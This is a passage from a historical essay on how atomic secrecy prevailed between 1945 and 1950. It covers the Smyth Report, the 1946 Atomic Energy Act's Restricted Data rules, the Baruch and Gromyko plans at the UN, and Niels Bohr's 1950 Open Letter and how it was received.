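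The officers may still have been right about what the plan would have needed in practice. In Oppenheimer's fuller version at Los Alamos, they said there could be no secret military installations "or it would not work". A secret base is an obvious place to hide an enrichment plant, and the Authority could not have ruled this out without access to such bases. If they were right, the Board had underestimated how much openness its plan required, and Bohr's complaint was about practicality as well as emphasis.

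Bohr and the Board also disagreed about the order of events. Bohr wanted governments to agree to openness first, and expected trust and control to follow. Under the Board's schedule, the last secrets would disappear only after the Authority had operated for years. The Board's order was easier to defend to Americans who feared giving something away for nothing, but it postponed the openness that Bohr thought would make the Russians willing to take part.

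Oppenheimer conceded that Bohr had been right in one respect, "because nothing happened". He remembered Bohr saying reproachfully that the situation called for action, and that making the bomb had been an action.

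## How secrecy won in American law and at the United Nations, 1945–1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal board wanted the United States to give up its atomic secrets in stages, in return for international control. The US government had already published some of them without asking for anything in return, when it released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. A year later Congress put much of what the report had left out under a new kind of legal secrecy, and by the end of 1946 the talks at the United Nations were deadlocked.

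### The Smyth Report as a boundary

Bush and Conant began planning an official history of the bomb project in the spring of 1944. They expected Americans to face hard decisions about atomic energy after the war, and thought nobody could make those decisions well without some basic facts. Smyth used this argument in his preface, writing that citizens could meet their responsibility for national policy "wisely only if they are informed".

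Groves had a different reason for backing the book. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that Groves worried secrecy would collapse through many small leaks if nobody knew where its limits were. Hundreds of thousands of people had worked on the project, and after Hiroshima their families and local newspapers would ask them about it. The book gave them a simple rule: they could talk about anything in it and nothing else. In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more, or tried to find out more, risked "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the early attempts at control, that Groves also wanted to justify the project's cost.

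Groves and his advisers wrote the first declassification rules for atomic weapons to decide what Smyth could include. Smyth could publish what was already known, what was fairly obvious, and what had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2012) describes how Groves allowed the basic nuclear physics but cut the bomb design work, plutonium metallurgy and much of the chemistry. He reasoned that ordinary scientists could not do this work anyway because they could not get the materials. Another government could, so these details were the most worth hiding from a rival state. Groves and Conant also asked Smyth to name more people, because Groves feared that scientists who felt overlooked might give away secrets while claiming credit.

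Truman himself approved the release on the advice of Stimson, Bush, Groves and others, Smyth recalled in an account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Quebec Agreement seemed to require British consent, and the British disliked the idea but gave way under pressure.

Some opponents of secrecy attacked the book, arguing that it gave the Soviet Union important information. They included David Lilienthal, Henry Wallace and Leo Szilard, the physicist who had urged the US government to start a bomb project in 1939. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they wanted to discredit the army's management of atomic energy and win support for civilian control. Their argument was awkward for people who also thought the secret could not last, but not necessarily inconsistent, because anyone who hoped to trade information for an agreement had reason to object when Groves gave it away.

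They were right that the Soviet government would read the book closely. The NKVD, the Soviet secret police, commissioned a translation with a print run of 30,000 copies. One copy reached a labour camp, where the future novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights. He later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail.

Groves thought the book would be of little use to Soviet scientists because he had removed the details. But a government starting a bomb project first has to choose among several very expensive ways of making the active materials, and it can lose years on a method that fails. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, notes that Smyth revealed the size of the effort and hinted at which methods might work. By leaving others out, he also hinted at which probably would not. Soviet spies were also reporting from inside the project, so it is hard to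 say how much the book added.

One of Groves's later cuts may have helped Soviet readers by showing them what he thought was important. In the first edition, Smyth mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and enough of them can stop the chain reaction. Groves removed the sentence about poisoning from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Soviet translators noticed the cut. When an American physicist checked the Russian edition in 1948, he found the missing sentence in it, word for word.

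### The polls and the spy scare

Zaidi and Dafoe cite polls from September 1945 in which about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, though about 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep the secret for long.

These answers are compatible, since people can expect to lose a secret and still refuse to give it away. But the question did not test what Bohr or Stimson had proposed, because neither man wanted to start by handing over the secret. The October polls came closer to testing their proposals. Only 17 per cent supported international control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs as weapons of war. Many people evidently liked the idea of a promise much more than an international body that could enforce it.

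Politicians who wanted secrecy could use the September figure. At the cabinet meeting of 21 September, Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, opposed sharing the secret, and he later sent Truman his reasons in a letter. According to a catalogue summary, listed as *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he appealed to public opinion, doubted that Russia could build a bomb, and credited Americans with a unique genius for technology. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, also wrote to oppose sharing information with Russia. He suggested that Truman ask Congress to take up the question, according to a summary of *Pages 56-57 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

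Public opinion favoured secrecy, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that domestic pressure also made Truman commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Most people believed there was a single "atomic secret", like a formula, that a spy could steal or a president could give away. Scientists tried hard, with little success, to explain that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was the industry, money and skill needed to build a bomb.

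Meanwhile, Congress was arguing about who should run atomic energy at home. The army backed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given the military a large role. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December that put civilians in charge. Truman wrote to McMahon on 1 February 1946, praising his committee's hearings and calling the subject urgent, according to a summary of *Pages 37-38 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. Confidential File*.

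That same month, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been working in Canada and the United States, seeking atomic information. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents about a spy ring. The news increased support for the May-Johnson bill and reduced support for international control. Rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge, and some scientists became less willing to speak up for control. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman then declined to support civilian control because the public increasingly wanted a strong military role.

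Groves, who was in charge of atomic secrecy, may have leaked the story to strengthen the case for more secrecy, though other historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves later played down how much the spies had achieved.

Most politicians concluded from the scandal that the secrecy rules had to be stricter. But the ring had operated under the strict wartime rules, so the scandal could also have supported the view that secrecy did not work against the Soviet Union and that the Americans might as well bargain with their information while it was still worth something.

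### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which became law on 1 August, was a compromise between the two camps. Congress created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians to take over from the army. It also set up a committee of officers who could object to the Commission's decisions on military matters and appeal to the president through the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy.

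Congress gave the new Commission, inside the United States, some of the powers that the Acheson-Lilienthal board had wanted an Atomic Development Authority to have worldwide. The Commission owned all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country. It also owned all plants that could make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time, and nobody else was allowed to own one. Private companies could still mine uranium, but needed a licence to move or sell it once it was out of the ground.

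Congress instead restricted information by creating a legal category called Restricted Data, defined as "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission had decided it could safely publish.

Information is normally free until an official classifies it, but under the Act, information on these subjects was secret until an official released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". If a physicist at a private university had used only published papers to work out a cheaper way of enriching uranium, her notes would have been Restricted Data as soon as she wrote them down, even though no official had seen them and no government had paid for them. Congress had defined the category by subject and made no exception for private work.

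She would not automatically have committed a crime by showing them to a colleague. A prosecutor had to prove either that she intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or that she had reason to believe someone would use the notes in that way. The penalties depended on which of these he could prove:

| What the prosecutor had to prove | Maximum penalty for disclosing Restricted Data |
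|---|---|
| She intended to injure the United States | Death, if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| She intended to help a foreign nation | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| She had reason to believe that someone would use the data for either purpose | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

Although only the Attorney General could order a prosecution, a scientist deciding whether to publish could hardly be sure what a jury would think she had reason to believe, so it was safest to ask the Commission or keep quiet. Anyone who wanted to work with Restricted Data also had to let the FBI investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty". Physicists who, like Bohr, had foreign friends could expect questions about them.

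Congress did recognise the drawbacks of secrecy. It told the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, which it called essential to progress. It also provided that any later treaty approved by the Senate would override the Act, so the law did not rule out international control.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, however, the Commission could not exchange information with other nations about the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" were in place. Bohr had wanted to approach Moscow early to make safeguards possible, and the Acheson-Lilienthal board had wanted to explain some of the theory while governments were still negotiating. The Act might still have allowed the board's first stage, because the Commission could release particular facts.

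The ban applied to allies too, although at Hyde Park Roosevelt had promised Churchill full collaboration after the war. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman ignored this promise once he found out about it. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement so secret that Congress could legislate against it without knowing it existed.

Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but kept the Restricted Data category, and the offences are still in the US Code.

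### What Baruch changed

The United Nations began work on controlling atomic energy before Congress finished the Act. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly voted 47 to 0 to create its own Atomic Energy Commission, according to the UN's voting record for *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946). This commission was separate from the American one of the same name and had twelve members, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

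In March Truman chose Bernard Baruch to represent the United States at the UN commission. Baruch was a wealthy financier with little knowledge of atomic energy, and Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and insisted on shaping the policy himself. He presented the result to the commission on 14 June.

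Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority but changed other parts of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe identify four important differences, although the original already contained part of one.

Baruch's best-known changes to Acheson and Lilienthal's plan concerned punishment and the veto. The plan would have given warning of a violation but set no penalties. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, so the Soviet Union could have built bombs and then blocked any action against itself. Baruch therefore proposed that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

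His critics, among them Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto he was fighting over did not matter. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote could neither force them to nor stop them. This argument is convincing for violations by the United States or the Soviet Union. The veto could have mattered more if a small country had cheated and a great power had wanted to shield it from penalties short of war. But that benefit was too minor to justify challenging the veto, which the Soviet Union regarded as its main protection in an organisation where it could usually expect to be outvoted.

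Baruch also wanted to leave much of uranium mining and refining to private companies. This weakened one of the original plan's best features, which was that the existence of any mine outside the Authority's control would prove a violation. Under Baruch's version, an inspector who found such a mine would still have to find out where the ore was going.

Finally, Baruch wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Acheson and Lilienthal had also put raw materials first, but Zaidi and Dafoe stress how little the United States would have given up at that stage. It could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan while keeping all its bombs, an option they call a "hidden U.S. veto".

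### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a different plan, the three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, to destroy any it had. A violation would be a crime against humanity, but each country would punish violators under its own laws. The plan would keep the veto and create two UN committees, one to organise the exchange of atomic information and the other to look for ways to make sure that countries kept the agreement.

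The three plans differed most over what should happen first:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | Only the Authority | Partly private companies | Each country |
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of uranium resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| Existing American bombs | Given up late, on a date the United States chooses | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |
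| Punishment | Not specified | By the United Nations, with no veto | By national courts, and by a Security Council with a veto |

Gromyko argued that distrust would grow as long as anyone kept producing weapons of mass destruction, the Australian delegation at the United Nations reported home. He asked why any country needed a stockpile if all of them agreed to use atomic energy only for the good of mankind. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, answered by listing weapons that governments had banned and then used anyway, including poisoned wells and certain explosive projectiles, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

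In July Gromyko answered the charge that violators of his plan would face only their own courts by saying that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, since only co-operation between nations could guarantee peace. Bohr held nearly the opposite view, that nations which distrusted one another could co-operate only once they could see what the others were doing. Gromyko wanted nations to make their promises first, and said little about letting others see what they were doing.

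Each government had good reasons to reject the other's plan. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their atomic weapons within months, with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Americans were also counting on those weapons to defend Western Europe, because they had sent most of their army home and the Soviet army was still large.

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners map its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and perhaps made more. The Soviet Union would also have had to accept punishment by majority vote in an organisation where most members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky later complained that the control agency would be an international trust that the United States would dominate through votes it could always count on. Baruch's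 threat of atomic punishment is unlikely to have helped, since only the United States could have carried it out.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt whether either side was negotiating in earnest by then. They think Gromyko did not expect the Americans to accept his plan, and that Truman had lost interest in control by mid-1946. These doubts matter for assigning blame, but the objections to each plan were sound either way, and a sincere government would have had to answer them too.

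### Wallace and the two cards

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, explained the Soviet objection better than Gromyko did. On 23 July 1946 he sent Truman a long letter urging him to build mutual trust with the Soviet Union (Wallace, 1946). According to a note by Truman, transcribed by the Truman Library, he had asked his whole cabinet for memoranda on foreign policy, but the others agreed with his policy and sent nothing substantial.

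In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow held just two cards: the Americans did not know how far Soviet scientists had got, or how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The Americans held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. Yet they were asking the Soviet government to show both its cards at once, and would decide afterwards "whether we want to continue to play the game".

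Wallace's criticism was partly unfair to Baruch. A treaty would have set out the later steps in advance, so the United States would have broken its word if it had stopped after the survey. Wallace also left out what the Americans had already disclosed in the Smyth Report. But if the United States had broken its word, it would still have kept what it learned from the survey. The Soviet government's only protection would have been a promise, and the Americans had rejected Gromyko's plan because it relied on promises.

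The Department of Commerce released the letter in September because it seemed likely to leak. Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reports that Wallace wanted a treaty even at the risk of being accused of appeasement, and even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had caught up. Wallace, the most senior critic of the American plan in the government, left after Truman demanded his resignation on 20 September. On 2 October Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of his plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace blamed the deadlock on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude, according to an editor's note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

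### The vote of 30 December 1946

On 5 December Baruch presented his main principles to the UN commission as a resolution and pressed for a decision by the end of the year. Gromyko asked for more time and stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December. He had cabled Baruch's text to Moscow only the day before, in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). He may have been stalling or waiting for instructions.

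On 30 December, at Lake Success, New York, ten members of the commission approved a report based on Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled the result home that evening as a decision of the Atomic Energy Commission. Kihss's New York Herald Tribune report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), gives the same body, date and count. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

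Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan and thought the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. The two sides had come closer on the veto, as Gromyko now accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But according to the Australian cable, he had two other objections. He complained that the report did not clearly put the control system under the Security Council. He also still insisted on banning atomic weapons first, whereas the majority wanted the ban to be one part of a larger treaty on control, so the two sides had not settled which of them would have to act first.

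The ten votes could not create a control system, because the commission had only approved recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nor could any treaty work without the Soviet Union. *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records the Council still discussing the recommendations in February 1947. By the middle of that year even Oppenheimer had given up, and he went to see Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

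### Advantage, politics and the order of disclosure

People often give three reasons for the failure: the Americans wanted to keep the bomb, Congress and the public would not have allowed a deal, and neither side trusted the other to go first. All three are true, but each would have needed a different remedy.

Domestic politics explains much of the American plan. Truman chose Baruch to please Congress. Baruch watched the opinion polls anxiously, and he could hardly compromise on the veto issue after telling the public so often that it was vital. The scientists who might have improved the plan spent most of 1946 lobbying over the Atomic Energy Act. Bohr's original proposal would have avoided much of this, because he wanted governments to talk before the public knew about the bomb. But domestic politics cannot explain why the Soviet Union refused, since Stalin did not answer to voters. Zaidi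 and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have produced an agreement, and this seems right. A more tactful delegate with the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would still have had to ask for access to Soviet uranium while the Americans kept their bombs.

Fear of losing an advantage was a separate obstacle, because a government that would rather keep its monopoly will reject even a fair agreement. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that without an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". He forecast a twenty-year lead, while Bush and Conant forecast three or four years. Officials who believed Groves had much less reason to bargain.

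Secrecy made it harder to find out who was right. Groves based his forecast partly on a secret Anglo-American programme to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of world output. He would not explain this to people who questioned his estimate. The officers planning for war did not know how large the American advantage was. In January 1946 one of their committees drew up a plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, to attack 17 Soviet cities. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947. The government overestimated the size and duration of the advantage it was reluctant to trade away, partly because secrecy kept the facts from its own officials.

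The dispute over who should disclose first would have remained even if both governments had preferred international control to an arms race. Two parties that distrust each other can sometimes exchange valuable things a little at a time, so that neither ever risks much. The Americans could do this because they had theory, engineering knowledge, factories and bombs to give up one after another. If Wallace was right, the Soviet Union had only two pieces of information to give, and it could not take either back. A survey thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have used up most of the Soviet bargaining power at the first stage. It might also have shown American bombers where to find the most important Soviet mines and plants, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security. Gromyko's plan put a similar burden on the Americans by asking them to disarm before they could check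 anything. Bohr had written that the concessions and the guarantee of security must come at the same time, but neither delegation proposed a schedule that would have achieved this.

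## The open world as a first step: Bohr's appeals of 1948 and 1950

In 1944 Bohr had treated openness as a condition of control, expecting governments to agree to open their factories as part of a bargain over the bomb. By 1948 the deadlock at the United Nations had convinced him that "a decisive initial step towards openness had to be made" before governments could agree on control. In the Open Letter, he wrote that the "sterility" of the talks had shown how much more confidence governments needed in one another.

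Bohr first took this idea to American officials in private. In the Los Alamos talk that Meade edited, Oppenheimer said that Bohr spoke to the Acting Secretary of State in 1946. Two years later John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee, arranged for Bohr to see George Marshall, the Secretary of State. Bohr wrote a memorandum, dated 17 May, as a basis for these conversations, which took place in Washington in June 1948.

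### The offer Bohr wanted Marshall to make

Bohr told Marshall that the American plan at the United Nations already recognised the need for openness. Since nobody could get agreement on the plan, he suggested making openness the main issue. He wanted the United States to offer, at a well-chosen moment, "immediate measures towards openness on a mutual basis". Countries would give one another access to information "of any kind desired" about their domestic conditions and developments. He did not say what the first measures should be.

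Because the measures would be mutual, the Americans would make the first offer but would not have to open anything until others agreed to do the same. Marshall could have told the General Assembly that the United States would admit foreign inspectors to any plant, and publish what it knew about atomic energy, if every other country did likewise. If the Soviet Union had refused, the Americans would still have had all their secrets. Baruch's plan had begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, whereas Bohr's offer did not require the Soviet government to reveal anything before the Americans did. This made it easier to start talks, but if the Soviet Union had accepted, the two governments would still have had to decide whose factories to open and in what order.

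Bohr thought the United States was the right country to make the offer because it had pioneered the new technology and so had valuable information to share. He also asked for much more than access to atomic plants. In 1945 he had hoped that openness about weapons would eventually help people learn how others lived. Now he made such knowledge central, because he thought the lack of contact between countries had distorted how they saw the facts and each other's motives. An inspector at a reactor can report how much plutonium it makes, but not whether the country's leaders are frightened or planning an attack.

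Bohr's method had changed too. In 1944 he wanted a private enquiry that both sides could forget if it went badly. The 1948 offer had to be public, because he was counting on people worldwide to hear about it and approve. He called it "a great issue" that would appeal to the highest aspirations of mankind.

Oppenheimer described the interview with Marshall as long, thoughtful and grave. Marshall was about to present the American position at the UN Assembly in Paris, and Bohr hoped he would say, "We are for doing away with secrets", but he did not. The Soviet blockade of Berlin had begun in June, which made it a bad time for conciliatory gestures. Marshall also could not have promised much on his own authority, because the Atomic Energy Act barred any exchange of industrial atomic information until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards.

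### What a refusal would cost

Bohr told Marshall that the difficulty of getting consent was no reason to hold back, because the offer would do good "irrespective of the immediate response". It would show that one country was ready to live with the others on terms where only "honest conviction and good example" counted, and it would encourage people fighting for human rights. Any government that refused would be in an awkward position, since refusing would amount to admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause.

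For this to work on the Soviet government, people whose opinion it cared about had to hear of the offer and see its refusal as a sign of weakness. The government controlled what people heard at home, but it had more to lose abroad. In the spring of 1950 a French peace group led by the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie was collecting signatures against the atomic bomb, in a campaign that began at a left-wing rally in Stockholm. The Federation of American Scientists noted that, according to Vienna radio, 100,000 people had signed there by 27 May. The Soviet government's friends were winning support by presenting it as the side that wanted peace, and a popular American offer could have embarrassed them.

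But the petition also suggests how Moscow could have avoided the embarrassment. A government can answer a call for openness with a counterproposal that sounds simpler, as Gromyko did in 1946 when he responded to Baruch's plan by proposing a ban on atomic weapons. Most newspaper readers would then see two competing peace plans rather than an offer and a refusal.

When Bohr's sentence about reluctant governments finally appeared in Russian, the Soviet editor, Suvorov, explained in brackets that the course Bohr had proposed was "true international cooperation". Bohr had meant openness. A Soviet reader could therefore agree with the whole altered sentence without seeing a reason for greater openness.

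Bohr's reasoning also applied to the Americans, who had declined even to make the offer. Few people would conclude that Marshall doubted the strength of American society. He had ordinary reasons for caution, and the Soviets could have had ordinary reasons to refuse, such as not wanting American bomber crews to know where Soviet factories were.

The plan had another drawback, which Bohr did not discuss. If a country benefits from making an offer even when others refuse it, they may suspect that it wants them to refuse. Bohr had warned in 1945 that a late approach might look like coercion. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and was already quarrelling with the Soviet government, so a public offer designed to be awkward to refuse ran the same risk. Refusing would probably have harmed Stalin somewhat, mainly in western Europe, but much less than accepting.

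### Whether an open society gives up less

An open society clearly gives up less in everyday matters. Anyone could already buy American newspapers and read what Congress had been told about the army, while the Soviet government would have had to change how it ruled. Bohr knew this and seems to have thought it an advantage. Writing to Marshall in 1948, he imagined "the whole picture of social conditions in every country" being open to comparison, and said that what this would mean "need hardly be enlarged upon". Oppenheimer quoted the sentence in The New York Review of Books. Bohr presumably expected the Soviet Union to compare badly. The sentence does not appear in the version of the memorandum he published in 1950, which Soviet officials could read.

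The United States had more to lose militarily, at least in 1948, because it had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviet test of August 1949 made American atomic secrets less valuable, so the Americans would have given up less by making the offer in 1950 than in 1948. But the Soviet government would have had to change just as much, and would have got less in return, because its own scientists had worked out how to build a bomb. And once Truman decided in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb, the Americans had a new lead to protect.

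Bohr conceded in the Open Letter that removing barriers would require "greater modifications in administrative practices" in countries that were building new social structures "in temporary seclusion" than in countries with long traditions of government and foreign contacts. He wrote that everyone else should therefore be ready to help them. This was a very polite description of Stalin's Soviet Union, and it is hard to imagine what the help would have been. Other countries could have sent engineers or lent money, but they could not have made it safe for that government to let its citizens compare their lives with those of foreigners.

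The concession also weakens Bohr's claim about refusal. If openness disadvantages some governments much more than others, they may refuse it for that reason, however strongly they believe in their cause. Bohr could have reduced the disadvantage by asking only for access to atomic plants and military preparations. But he thought governments had failed to agree on atomic control because they distrusted each other about everything else, so a narrower offer would have left out what he now considered the main problem.

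### The Open Letter of June 1950

Bohr dated his *Open Letter to the United Nations* 9 June 1950. He began by explaining why he was writing, then described his wartime efforts and quoted at length from the memoranda of 1944 and 1945. He then turned to the failure of the UN talks and the memorandum to Marshall. About half of the letter consisted of documents two to six years old, and only the last part, roughly a fifth, was a new appeal.

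Bohr explained that he was going public because the UN negotiations, which he had not wanted to disturb, had failed, and he hoped that an account of his experiences would help to restart the discussion. He had also run out of private channels, having tried Roosevelt, Churchill and Marshall. Aaserud sees the letter as merging two approaches that Bohr had kept apart, because he used it to tell the public both what he believed and how he had tried to persuade statesmen in confidence. Bohr stressed that he had consulted no government and had worked on no secret project since 1945. Readers on either side might otherwise have suspected him of speaking for the other, or for his former employers.

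In the new part of the letter, Bohr compared nations to citizens. He wrote that people in one country can work together for the common good only if they know the conditions there, and that nations likewise need free access to information that affects their relations. The comparison leaves out the police and the courts, which protect citizens who are open with their neighbours. Bohr partly anticipated this objection by accepting that the world might eventually need international authorities, but he thought that only full mutual openness could create confidence and guarantee security. He therefore disagreed with people such as Einstein, who wanted to begin with a world government.

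Bohr was slightly more flexible than he had been during the war about how much had to be open. He wrote that any argument for keeping a barrier must be weighed against the benefits of removing it, which implies that some barriers might survive. He also asked for less to begin with, arguing that any initiative from any side to remove obstacles to information would help, and that even a common declaration in favour of an open world would improve the prospects for security.

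Bohr extended the argument beyond physics in a single sentence, writing that even medical science had created "means of extinguishing life on a terrifying scale", which would threaten civilisation unless nations could establish universal confidence and responsibility. He was presumably thinking of biological weapons. In 1945 he had argued that atomic control was feasible because nobody could make the active materials without enormous plants. Bacteria can be grown without such plants, and inspectors would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to count.

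This makes biology a harder case for openness than atomic energy. A country that published the design of an atomic bomb could still hope that nobody would get the material to build one. If it published how to make a disease more deadly, a reader would face far fewer obstacles to making a weapon. Perhaps this is why Bohr asked here for confidence and responsibility and did not mention inspection. But confidence between governments would not restrain a small group that had read the published research, and he did not explain how open biological research should be.

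Bohr wrote that great countries might soon compete over weapons able to wipe out the population of large areas and make parts of the earth temporarily uninhabitable. He did not name the Soviet test or the hydrogen bomb, but most readers would have understood the reference. By 1950 he was asking two countries to stop the arms race he had tried to prevent in 1944.

### How people received it

Bohr released the letter in Copenhagen on 12 June, according to *Scientist Warns of Danger of Atomic Deadlock* (1950), a short item in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star based on a United Press report. The item said that Bohr wanted a free exchange of scientific information to break the atomic deadlock. This was only one part of his proposal, and the part that sounded most like giving away the atomic secret. The newspaper also left out the reference to medicine in his sentence about extinguishing life,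 so he seemed to be repeating a familiar warning about the bomb.

American scientists understood him better. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1950) of 19 July explained that Bohr wanted far more than looser rules about technical secrets. The scientists guessed from his cautious style that the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans had seemed to him "somewhat too little and too late". They also thought he had confidence in "the propaganda value of a clear stand for openness". The phrase is fair, but it shows that even sympathetic Americans could see the offer as a Cold War move. The federation sent out extra copies for the cost of postage, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprinted the letter in July as *For an Open World* (1950).

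By then the United States was at war. North Korean troops had invaded the South on 25 June, less than two weeks after Bohr released the letter. The same newsletter reported that a senator and a congressman wanted to threaten North Korea with the atomic bomb. On 12 July the House of Representatives passed a bill allowing the heads of several agencies to suspend employees as security risks. It had added the Departments of Commerce and Justice to the list in five minutes. Even so, officials were slowly relaxing some atomic secrecy, with plans to distribute declassified reports more widely and publish a book on the effects of atomic weapons. The federation thought the likely reasons included the Soviet test and industry's wish to take part in atomic energy, and did not mention Bohr's letter among them.

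The war helps explain why the public stopped discussing the letter so soon, but not why governments ignored the proposal, since Marshall had already passed up the chance to make it in 1948. Aaserud thinks Bohr came closest to putting his ideas into effect when he met Roosevelt in August 1944.

Some of the strongest criticism came from Bohr's friend Léon Rosenfeld, a Belgian physicist and Marxist who had worked closely with him since 1930. According to *Cold War ideology and international science politics* (Jacobsen, 2006), Rosenfeld's politics led him to outbursts against Bohr's political activities that were quite untypical of their work together. They clashed over the open world, among other subjects.

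In Denmark the letter remained a reference text. After a group of scientists appealed to the government in December 1960, the country's atomic information committee, Atomoplysningsudvalget, produced a report on nuclear weapons. The report included Bohr's letter at the back, after two papers on radiation, genetics and leukaemia. In Britain, Bohr's obituary in The Times described the letter as an eloquent plea for a world in which nobody could prepare a war in secret.

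No Russian text of Bohr's 1950 open letter appeared until October 1985, when a Soviet physics journal printed one for the centenary of his birth. Hardly any Soviet citizens could have read the letter before then, so the authorities had not needed to reject its proposal in front of them. In his preface to the Russian text, Suvorov blamed the letter's failure on countries that wanted an atomic monopoly and had met Bohr's ideas with "unconcealed irritation". Churchill and Roosevelt had certainly been irritated in 1944, but the Soviet Union had already ended the monopoly by 1950.

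### Why he would not sign other appeals

Soon after the letter came out, Bohr was publicly asked to sign the Stockholm Appeal, the petition against atomic weapons that Joliot-Curie's group was circulating. He flatly refused because it contained no call for openness. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, reportedly called the appeal "basic hypocrisy".

Bohr's objection was different from Acheson's and would have applied even to an honest petition. Under a ban on atomic weapons like the one Gromyko proposed in 1946, each government makes a promise but has no way to check whether the others have kept theirs. If Bohr had signed, he would have backed putting promises before knowledge, the order he argued against in his own letter. He may also have worried about his reputation in Washington, where people had once suspected him of being too friendly with the Russians.

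Bohr's decision not to sign the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 suggests that the politics of the Stockholm campaign were not his main objection. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had written this warning about nuclear war for scientists of different political views to sign. Einstein wrote to Bohr on 2 March to encourage him to support Russell's campaign, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 55782* (1994). *BRACERS Record Detail for 55769* (1996) shows that Russell sent Bohr the text on 5 April with a list of suggested signatories. On 20 April, Bohr wrote to Russell and also to the physicist Max Born about whether to sign, according to *BRACERS Record Detail for 122413* (2013).

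Aaserud attributes both refusals to differences between Bohr and other campaigners in their aims and methods. Born, Einstein and Joliot-Curie signed the manifesto. Its resolution, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully, but it did not ask them for openness.

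Bohr's consistency lost him allies. The other two appeals attracted a mass movement and some of the world's most famous scientists, while he had a long letter and no organisation. He could have signed the manifesto and kept arguing for openness, since nothing in its resolution contradicted his position. But he preferred talking to statesmen in confidence, and after 1950 he went back to doing so, with little success.

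### What he did instead

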